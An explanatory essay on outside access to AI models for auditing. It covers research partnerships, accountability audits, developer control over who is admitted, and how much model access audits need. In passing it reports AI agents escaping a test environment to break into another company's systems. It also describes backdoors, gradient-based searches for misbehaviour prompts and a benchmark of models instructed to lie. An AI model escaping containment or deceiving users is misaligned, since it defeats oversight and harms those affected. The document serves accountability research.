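# Cooperative research access and adversarial accountability access to AI models

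## Two purposes of outside access to AI models

Companies that develop large AI models test them in-house. Outsiders such as university scientists, auditing firms, regulators, reporters and campaign groups also want to test them, and what they can find out depends on how they get access and on what terms.

An academic and a journalist might study the same chatbot for different reasons. The academic is working with the company's scientists to find out why the model sometimes invents facts. She needs the company's engineers to give her access to its internals, explain how they built it and keep one version running until her experiments are finished. She loses little if the company reads her paper a month early to check for trade secrets. The journalist wants to know whether the chatbot gives teenagers advice on extreme dieting, which the company has told the public it will not do. He can do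 much of the work from an ordinary account, and he would rather the company did not know about it, because engineers who had seen his questions could fix only those answers. It would matter a great deal to him if the company could read his article a month early or remove passages from it.

The academic has *cooperative research access*, which a developer grants to outsiders it has accepted as partners. The developer sets the terms and can withdraw the access. The journalist needs *accountability access*, which lets outsiders test a developer's conduct and claims even against the developer's wishes. This access need not come from the developer, since a law or regulator may provide it, or outsiders may be able to buy the product.

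An *adversarial audit* is one done without the developer's cooperation or against its interests. "Adversarial" here describes the relationship between the two parties, not an attack on the model, although machine-learning researchers also use the word for inputs designed to make a model fail. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), written by an organization that carries out such audits, lists journalists, social scientists, members of affected communities and ordinary users among the possible auditors. Eticas itself audited VioGén, a tool used in Spain to assess the risk of gender-based violence. It could not obtain the database it wanted, so it used a public record of homicide victims and went through a civil society group, the Ana Bella Foundation, to reach women who had suffered violence. According to the guide, an adversarial audit can start only once a system is in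 use and its effects are visible, and it does not give a complete assessment of the system.

### Who audits, and how much they see

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a *first-party audit*, the company checks its own product. In a *second-party audit*, a contractor hired by the company checks it. In a *third-party audit*, someone with no contract with the company checks it.

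These definitions come from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms. Its first-party examples include in-house ethics teams at Microsoft and Twitter. As a second-party example, it cites ORCAA, a consultancy that audited the job-screening company HireVue. In the best-known third-party case, the investigative newsroom ProPublica analyzed a commercial system that scored criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. ProPublica showed that the system wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

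*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws the lines differently. It says that a third party can be a body the company engaged, and that journalism does not conventionally count as auditing. The term "third-party audit" therefore doesn't establish that the auditor was independent of the company, and readers need to check who contracted with the auditor.

A different set of terms describes how much the auditor sees. A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Software then picks a word, and the user sees only the words picked. With *black-box access*, the auditor sees only the outputs, as a user does. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the word probabilities. *White-box access* gives the auditor access to the model's full internal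 workings.

Frida Polli, head of the hiring-software company pymetrics, told the trade publication TechTarget that checking an algorithm's outputs for bias is like emissions testing, because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust without understanding its engine. She was recommending black-box access, and her own company's product was the kind of system being tested. Extending the comparison, a mechanic who plugs a reader into the car's diagnostic socket has grey-box access, and one who takes the engine apart has white-box access.

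Black-box and white-box access are less distinct than their names suggest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as a scale that runs from the output to the word probabilities and then through the hidden layers one at a time, from last to first. Even full access on this scale covers only the model. A journalist who wants to know whether the company really ran the safety tests it advertised needs records and people willing to talk, which access to the model's layers can't provide.

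### Five questions about any arrangement

Five questions about the terms of access are a better guide than either set of labels to whether an outsider can hold a developer to account. A hired contractor may have white-box access but no right to publish, while a stranger with an ordinary account may be free to publish everything. The questions cover many of the design features that Raji and colleagues found in audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes.

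| Question | Toward cooperative research access | Toward accountability access |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer | A regulator, an independent body, or the examiner |
| Who sets the questions? | The developer and its partner, in advance | The examiner, without notice if need be |
| Who controls publication? | The developer, often through a *redaction right*: a contractual power to remove information from the report before publication | The examiner |
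| Who can end the access? | The developer | Only someone with no stake in the findings, such as a court |
| What must happen after a bad finding? | Whatever the partners agreed, which may be nothing | Someone with power over the developer learns of it and can act |

In a recent case, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One outside investigation followed. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A security failure with an outside victim is clearly a matter of accountability, yet the terms on questions and publication were close to those of a research partnership. California's SB 53 did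 not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it obliges frontier developers to report only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

Even when anyone can sign up to use a product, the company has ways to stop an auditor whose work it dislikes. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an account of policy ideas by the auditing researcher Deb Raji, reports that some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to keep outside auditors from gathering data. An auditor in that position may be unable to finish the audit, despite having freely chosen its questions.

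### From undercover testers to algorithm audits

Auditing people without their agreement began with housing. In the United States, fair housing groups used audits to check complaints. When a Black applicant reported that a landlord had turned her away from a vacant apartment, the group sent a white person with similar means to ask about the same apartment. If the landlord offered it to the white visitor, the group had strong evidence of discrimination. Researchers saw that repeating this test on a sample of landlords and agents could measure discrimination across a whole market. *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost*, Yinger's history and analysis of this work, dates the first small American research study to 1955 and a large British one to 1967.

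The method reached national scale in 1977, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sponsored 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reported that about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, shopped for homes advertised in newspapers. Members of a pair gave similar accounts of their income and needs, so race was the only obvious difference between them, and each separately recorded how the agent treated them. The study found discrimination in both sales and rentals.

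The steps HUD's researchers took to keep housing discrimination research apart from prosecution are the closest precedent for separating the two purposes of access to AI models. Turner and James (2015) distinguish research testing from enforcement testing in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. A research team draws a representative sample and puts every tester through the same procedure so that its results hold for the market in general. An enforcement team documents one encounter with one agent and adapts its procedure to the case, because it wants to win in court. Research testers did not see the results of their own tests and could not sue over them. In later studies, the research organization gave HUD the individual results under a contract that barred their use as evidence against specific housing providers but let officials use them to decide where to send enforcement testers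 next.

In the 1982 *Havens* case, the Supreme Court held that a tester who meets discrimination may sue the agent, even though she never wanted the home. Yinger points out that this gave people hired to collect data a financial interest in finding discrimination, and many studies therefore required their testers to waive the right to sue.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. Landlords did not agree to either sort of test, whereas an AI developer invites its research partners in. The consequences of a finding, the last of the five questions, separated research from enforcement in housing. Federal law also gave everyone, including testers, a right to truthful information about available housing, and people who test AI models may lack a comparable right. Turner and James credit the early court cases with allowing large studies to proceed without legal challenge.

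Social scientists applied the same idea to jobs. In a typical hiring test, they send employers matching résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. The employers must not know about the test, which breaks the ordinary rule that people consent to being research subjects, and some employers who spend time on the fictitious applicants have done nothing wrong. Researchers have generally accepted this because they consider the evidence important and hard to get any other way. Journalists also use the method. *Testing the Market*, a teaching case, describes how the newspaper *Newsday* sent paired testers undercover to look for housing discrimination on Long Island, in a three-year investigation published in 2019.

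*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed extending such tests from landlords to online platforms. It credits the audit study to HUD economists in the 1970s, somewhat later than housing histories do. Its opening example of why software needs such scrutiny is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. SABRE tended to list American's own flights first, even when other flights were shorter and cheaper, and the airline's president told Congress that this preference was why the airline had built the system. In 1984 regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

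Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. One of them, the sock puppet audit, descends directly from undercover testing. A program poses as users with different characteristics, and the researcher compares what the platform shows each of them. A housing study covered hundreds of landlords, and no single one mattered much to the result, but a study of web search in a country where Google holds nearly the whole market is a study of Google. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits have an "inherently oppositional character" and resemble investigative reporting more than a survey, since the target is one company with the means to fight back. AI models also come from a small number of developers, so the same point applies to audits of them.

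### The ends of a range

Most real arrangements lie between the academic's and the journalist's, and a single evaluator can resemble one on publication and the other on who chose the questions. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, coined the term "cooperative audit" for a case of this kind. Academics from Northeastern University examined the job-screening software of pymetrics, Polli's company, which gave them source code and internal documents that a journalist could hardly have obtained. The academics limited the audit to five questions about the company's fairness guarantees, chiefly its promise to follow the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which the lowest-scoring group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest-scoring group's. They found that the software met this standard.

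Wilson and colleagues say that pymetrics staff helped with the background, design and discussion of their paper but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Costanza-Chock and colleagues say that the company also funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. By the definitions above, it was a second-party audit, though the full method and results were published at a peer-reviewed conference. ORCAA's audit of HireVue was also second-party, but HireVue required people to accept a non-disclosure agreement to read the final report.

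An evaluator can also serve both purposes. In 1977 a Milwaukee fair housing group and 39 of its testers filed a discrimination complaint with HUD, and they later sued four companies in federal court. Shortly before it began this legal action, according to PRRAC, a civil rights research organization, the group had been approached about joining HUD's first national study, whose results were meant for research. An AI company's academic partner may likewise find something the company would rather not disclose. She then needs the same terms of access as a journalist, and the agreement she signed at the start determines whether she has them.

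At present, outside assessors do not often have both deep access to AI models and independence from the developer. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 they would welcome *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) noted, however, that the companies choose the reviewers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products anyone can use. When assessors do see non-public information, the developer can substantially influence when they work, what they cover and what they publish.

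## Who is admitted when the developer chooses

A developer's choice of research partners can affect what the public learns about a model even if the developer never changes a word of what they write. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer decides who gets access.
2. The access runs out, and the same developer decides whether to renew it.
3. Researchers know this and want to keep their access.
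4. The developer therefore admits fewer of the people likely to report damaging findings, or those people hold back once they are in.

If all of this is true, research from partnerships will make models look better than they are. But a developer that controls access may still want to admit critics, because they find faults that its own staff missed and it can fix them before customers notice. The claim that developers keep critics out therefore needs separate evidence.

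Program rules and contracts can show whether a developer controls entry and renewal. A program in which an outside body chose the researchers would be a counterexample to developer control. Researchers would have to be asked whether they trim their plans, including those who dropped a project or never applied. If partners who had published damaging results kept their access as often as other partners, renewal decisions would be little cause for concern.

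Admissions are the hardest part to check because only the developer knows whom it rejected. Someone with those records could compare accepted and rejected applicants of similar skill. Otherwise, researchers could use paired testing, as in studies of housing discrimination, and submit pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has criticized the company before. If critics were admitted as often as others, the case against letting developers choose would be much weaker.

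At least one major program fits the second step. OpenAI's credits for researchers expire after a year and cannot be extended or renewed, so anyone who wants more must apply again. On the third step, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) discusses Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. The paper also examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's computing or models were at most partly independent. That result partly reflects the paper's definition of independence, which requires that evaluators be able to test adversarially without risking their access. The study shows that these teams were open to pressure, but not that any of them softened a finding.

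### Seven companies in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated outside researchers. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) It checked whether each company ran a program for researchers, explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons when it blocked someone, and let that person appeal.

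OpenAI had a researcher program, and Anthropic had an early, limited one. Meta had released Llama 2 for download, so researchers could run it on their own machines. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no program. Cohere's policy allowed stress testing if testers reported any prohibited output to the company. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). They also found that only Google and Inflection gave blocked users any reason. Applicants rejected from researcher programs often heard nothing. A policy brief on the same review, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, called the companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

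Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most accounts. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but described the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their review. Southen had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing an account was expensive because the company gave no refunds and blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had banned.

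These cases show that companies cut off people doing legitimate research. They are weaker evidence that companies punish criticism, since an automatic filter for forbidden prompts would suspend friendly and hostile researchers alike.

The review also drew on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The participants had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs. They also described an incentive to study tamer problems, such as mild attacks on text models rather than attacks that produce offensive images. The participants had a stake in the matter, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the discussions left out researchers who had avoided the field or had given up for fear of legal trouble. The discussions therefore can't show how often researchers hold back.

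### Who can apply now

OpenAI and Anthropic still run programs that give researchers free credits to use their models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 per researcher. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications every three months and then emails applicants. This policy, if followed, would end the silence that researchers complained about in 2024. Anthropic's credits are for work on AI safety and alignment (making models do what people intend).

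Both companies have also introduced *trusted access* programs. Their models block many requests about hacking or biology, because an answer that helps a defender or a doctor could also help an attacker. Under trusted access, the company relaxes some of those blocks for users it has vetted. The main examples are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* and the scheme in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

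The last column of the table below is an interpretation of the companies' rules, because they don't publish decisions on journalists or campaigners. The disclosures for Anthropic's research credits come from an earlier version of its application process, described in Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*.

| Program | Who can apply | What applicants disclose | Could a journalist or campaign group qualify? |
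|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research credits | People at universities or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | A research proposal, and an affiliation that OpenAI can confirm | A campaign group that does research could; a newspaper reporter probably could not |
| Anthropic research credits | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | In 2024: institution, role, online profiles, a short research plan and links to earlier alignment work | Possibly, with a suitable topic and relevant work to show |
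| Anthropic cybersecurity | Individuals for the lowest of three tiers; organizations for all three | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, registration details for organizations, a description of their security work, and proof of expertise for the middle tier | Only if they do security work themselves |
| OpenAI cybersecurity | Individuals and organizations | Identity, planned defensive uses and, for organizations, their security capabilities | Only if they do security work, and only on systems they own or have permission to test |
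| OpenAI biology | Organizations | Affiliation, proposed research, and controls against misuse by their own staff | A biosecurity nonprofit might; a newsroom almost certainly could not |

How much a rejection matters depends on what the program offers. OpenAI's research credits work only on public models, and Anthropic's program also excludes unreleased and experimental ones. A rejected applicant can pay for an ordinary account and run the same tests. Having to pay a thousand dollars may stop a graduate student's project, but it won't stop a national newspaper. OpenAI also lists misuse, fairness and red teaming among the topics it wants to support, so its rules do not exclude people who look for faults.

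OpenAI's terms give it influence over repeat applicants. Researchers who ask for more credits must describe their progress, so OpenAI can learn how a project is going before deciding whether to support it further. A researcher who moves to another university must also reapply.

Trusted access is different because money alone can't buy it. A reporter studying what the public can get from a chatbot, like the one investigating dieting advice, is better off with an ordinary account. But a reporter studying whether the vetting works, or what the model will do for people who pass it, needs trusted access. The rules are written for a different kind of applicant. Because Anthropic built its program for defense, it lists an organization's main business as one possible reason for refusal. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".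 Neither rule mentions critics, but an organization whose business is investigating AI companies fits poorly under both.

The requirements get stricter as the models get more capable or the company removes more blocks. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for its highest cybersecurity tier. OpenAI offers its specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible institutions doing legitimate scientific research (*Request access*). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement and request an application through their account representative.

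The companies also keep different powers to end access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms are broader, letting the company do whatever it considers necessary to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. Someone could read that to cover a researcher whose findings hurt sales, although nothing in the terms shows that OpenAI has used it that way. Customers who breach the terms must also cover costs that others claim from OpenAI as a result, a risk that a small campaign group may be unable to take.

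Eligibility rules can also exclude whole disciplines. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open only to faculty members and postdoctoral researchers in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computer science who have a relevant publication from the past three years. The eligible fields do not include sociology or law, whose scholars might study the effects of AI on workers or defendants.

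In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) looked at ten programs that were open to academic or nonprofit researchers in September 2026, six of them run by AI developers. According to two separate model-assisted readings of the public terms, five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution and six did not state how long access would last. A researcher who doesn't know when access will end can't easily plan to wait until then to publish a damaging result.

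The developer's choice of partners matters most for data that outsiders can't buy. In February 2026 Anthropic began letting three outside groups study summaries of how people use Claude, its AI model. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it chose groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organization METR because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. The partners chose their own research questions and were free to publish findings inconvenient to Anthropic, which is good evidence against the idea that partners must stay quiet. But groups without an existing relationship with Anthropic had no obvious way to get access.

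### A hundred applicants

By choosing which researchers to admit, a developer can change the share of published studies that report a flaw. Suppose 100 researchers apply to study a model that has a serious flaw. Fifty of them would report the flaw. The other 50 would not, because they would study something else, miss the flaw or play it down. If the developer admits 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, it admits 5 researchers who would report the flaw and 30 who would not. If each publishes one study, 5 of the 35 studies, or 14 percent, report the flaw. If the developer had admitted everyone, 50 percent of the studies would have reported it.

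The odds that an admitted person is a critic equal the odds in the whole pool multiplied by the ratio of the critics' admission rate to the others'. Here the pool is evenly split and the critics' admission rate is one-sixth of the others', so the odds are one to six. Halving both admission rates would leave the odds unchanged. Adding places while keeping the same ratio would also leave them unchanged, so expanding a program does not necessarily make it fairer.

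The imbalance gets worse if critics leave the flaw out of their papers to protect their chances of renewal. If two of the five do so, only 3 of the 35 studies report it, or about 9 percent.

The percentage hardly matters for some purposes, because five sound reports of a serious flaw are enough to expose it, and a regulator needs only one. Selection does more damage when there are few places. If the developer picks three of those 35 researchers at random, there is a 62 percent chance that none of them will report the flaw, compared with 12 percent if it picks three from the original hundred.

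A reader can't tell from the 35 published studies alone whether the developer admitted people fairly, because fair admission would produce the same result if only one researcher in seven in the pool would have reported the flaw. The reader would also need to know who applied. Even a count of applications and rejections by type of institution would help. Lavinda found that seven of the ten programs reported no measure of how researchers had used their access or what came of it.

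### The developer's reply

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access, since places are scarce and reviewing applications takes staff time. Longpre and colleagues themselves suggest that backlogs may explain why some applicants heard nothing back. Wider access also burdens developers beyond the expense of free credits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that wider access would make evaluations more rigorous and increase trust, but warns that it could strain the companies' staff and, though this is unlikely, expose proprietary information.

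Scarcity explains why a developer rejects some applicants, but not which ones it rejects. A developer with 35 places could publish its minimum standards and draw lots among everyone who met them. In the example, that would return the expected share of critical studies to 50 percent without adding places.

Vetting makes more sense when the access itself is dangerous. Someone who wants help writing attack software can claim it is for research, and checking identities and organizations makes it harder to lie about this. That risk justifies asking who applicants are and how they will secure their accounts, but not whether they are likely to embarrass the company. It is also a weak reason to vet applicants for research credits on models that anyone can already use.

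The developer can also argue that expertise matters. The example assumed that everyone who would report the flaw would be right. If many of the critics lacked the skills to test a model properly, their lower admission rate might just reflect good judgment. Unskilled partners waste engineers' time and may publish false alarms. There is a good case for starting a pilot with new tools, like the one at Anthropic, with people who can work around problems.

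But knowing the developer is a poor measure of a researcher's expertise. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outside researchers found in models after release, including safety training that failed in less widely spoken languages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the number of people willing to do such testing in the thousands, far more than companies employ or hire for it. It also counts independence from developers as a strength in an evaluator, but a scheme that gives credit for existing relationships puts independent evaluators at a disadvantage.

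### Letting someone else decide

Applicants can be vetted without the developer's favoritism if someone else decides whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, government bodies or civil society groups review applications. The developer would give each approved organization its own access key, and the organization would decide which researchers to admit and take responsibility for any misuse traced to its key. As a precedent, Longpre and colleagues cite Meta, which used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media users. They suggest a trial with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI companies already donate credits to researchers.

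Bodies other than AI developers run four of the ten programs in Lavinda's study, so the developer does not always decide who gets access. A University of Toronto institute awards credits for Claude, for example, and Stanford HAI awards credits for Google's cloud services. But these programs distribute credits and computing time, which researchers can also buy, and they serve academics and nonprofits rather than newsrooms.

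Independent review would add delay and cost, since someone has to pay the reviewers. They need enough technical knowledge to judge a proposal and enough security knowledge to spot an impostor. They may also have their own favorites, such as well-known universities. An organization that must answer for misuse has good reason to refuse unusual applicants, and it may see a critic with no institution behind her as the riskiest.

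A second institution can also delay research after the developer has granted access. Lavinda reports that a provider awarded her a 25-seat AI workspace, but her university required a review even for free tools. Her request generated an automatic ticket, and 18 days later she had received no substantive reply. This is one case, told by the person who was waiting, and it concerned permission to use an award rather than the award itself. Still, an understaffed reviewing body could keep a researcher waiting in the same way while the model she wanted to study went out of date.

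Longpre and colleagues also offer a less demanding alternative, in which the developer still decides who gets access but has to explain its decisions. The developer would publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and give reasons. Researchers would register their projects in advance, including any topics that would normally break the rules, and could appeal if the company suspended them, ideally to an independent reviewer. This would work well for an academic partner but badly for a journalist, because registering would reveal to the company what he planned to test. An outside body could instead hold the registration in confidence and disclose it only if the company suspended the account.

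A developer that fully delegates review still has some control if it chooses the reviewing organizations. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could approve only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones. They therefore want NAIRR to help assemble the network of reviewers, starting with trusted universities and research nonprofits such as AI2, EleutherAI and MLCommons. A newspaper or campaign group would still have to persuade one of these organizations to vouch for it and to accept the blame if something went wrong.

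## How much model access, data and computing an audit needs

How much access an outside auditor needs depends on what she wants to find out. She can learn a lot about whether a hiring model favors men by sending it applications and comparing the results for men and women. But even years of questioning a model might not settle whether its developer trained it to hide its reasoning.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that access to a model's outputs is the one thing every auditor must have, but they described it as a minimum that is often not enough. This is compatible with the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) that auditors who see only outputs miss too much.

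### What each kind of access can establish

Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who studies only the data and procedure can't determine how the finished model behaves. Anything she finds by querying the finished model is true of that model. Querying also takes few resources, reveals few trade secrets and still works after the developer changes the design.

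Casper and colleagues give several reasons why an audit needs more than a model's outputs. A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. She will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, because she has no reason to type the trigger. She also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, she can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer, which matters if someone later gets around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

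Full access gives the auditor better tools. She can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Without gradients, she relies much more on trial and error. She can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on her own examples, to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its safety training normally suppresses.

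Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Cen and Alur give the example of a formula Facebook used to rank posts, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about the weighting much earlier.

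The table below combines these two accounts.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system behaves on the inputs she tries | How it behaves on other inputs, and why |
| Word probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently | What happens in the layers underneath |
| Full internals, with fine-tuning | Rare failures, suppressed abilities and some of the mechanism behind an answer | Why the developer built the model that way |
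| Training data | Missing groups, private or copyrighted material | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer rewarded | How the finished model behaves |
| Internal documents and staff | What the developer tested, knew and decided | Whether the documents and answers are accurate |

Evaluators also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats model access, information about the model and time as separate needs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

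The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators see outputs and receive basic information, which may be enough to evaluate a minor update. The middle level adds word probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the developer's own test methods, and suits a model much more capable than the last one. The highest level adds the full internals and the developer's complete test reports. The paper describes the middle level as something developers can clearly provide today. When the paper appeared in January 2026, there was no public record of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed model.

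The paper says that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", since a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs even for someone who has all the training data. But it also says that access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because they give a precise estimate from fewer queries.

### How sure the auditor has to be

The amount of evidence an audit needs also depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a rule. Suppose a rule says that a hiring model's selection rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The quantity to test is

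g = |selection rate for men − selection rate for women| − 0.05

and the model complies if g is zero or less. The auditor can only estimate g from the applications she sends. She therefore starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and measures a gap of 8 points. If about half of all applicants pass, chance alone will typically shift the measured gap by about 1/√400, or 5 points, in either direction. The true gap could easily be 4 points, which is legal, or 12, which is not. On this evidence, the model passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if the law presumes noncompliance. The auditor would need about 3,000 applications to overturn a presumption of compliance at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming the measured gap stayed at 8 points.

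The presumption also affects what companies disclose. Cen and Alur point out that a company has no incentive to hand over more data if the law presumes it compliant. If the law presumes it noncompliant, it has to produce evidence that it complies. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, calls for enough data to be "statistically significant" but doesn't say which presumption applies.

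### Measuring what access is worth

Arguments about access often treat it as the only thing an auditor lacks. Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps compared with more queries and more computing power. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose something to audit, such as the gap in a hiring model's selection rates.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error in her estimate of the gap.
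3. Build a *probe*, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes whatever she can get from the model and returns an answer. The researchers train it on cases where they know the truth and score it on other cases.
4. List the auditor's resources and choose several amounts of each.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of those amounts. The combinations form the *resource grid*.
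6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design doesn't look like a lack of resources.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that scored the same. These *level curves* work like the contour lines that join points of equal height on a map.

If a level curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, deeper access doesn't improve the audit. The results are lower bounds, since someone might design a better probe that uses the same resources.

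Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing. Access ranged along their scale from the model's output back to its first hidden layer, with a raw score in place of word probabilities for simple yes-or-no models. They measured data by the number of queries or example replies, and computing by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. This measure of computing is narrow because it leaves out the cost of running a large model for days, which can be a serious expense for an outside group.

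### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The fairness experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no answer. Each took five numbers as input, one of which showed which of two groups a person belonged to. Goyal and colleagues trained each classifier on 5,000 invented cases and adjusted the training so that some treated the groups alike and others treated them very differently. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups from 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries. The researchers trained probes on 1,155 classifiers, tuned them on 242 and tested them on the remaining 253.

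Deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave an accurate estimate. Deeper access helped little because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

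In the second experiment, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. (A developer could also substitute a whole model, which is a separate problem.) Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this test. For each query, they chose a substitute input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones.

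They scored the probe by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no answer, the score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of the actual input. Going beyond about 100 queries per model added little.

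How much access an auditor needs here depends on how careful the cheat is. In a trial version, the researchers simply swapped in the most similar input with the opposite answer. These inputs were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and a probe that received the raw score caught nearly all of them.

The setup may also make the auditor's position look somewhat worse than it is. The classifiers followed arbitrary rules, so the auditor could not infer from a query what the honest answer should be. A real auditor who sent a hiring model an outstanding application and got a rejection would have some reason to be suspicious.

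### Lies, and a trade that works only sometimes

The third experiment used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In one example, Llama told the user that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a traditional dish.

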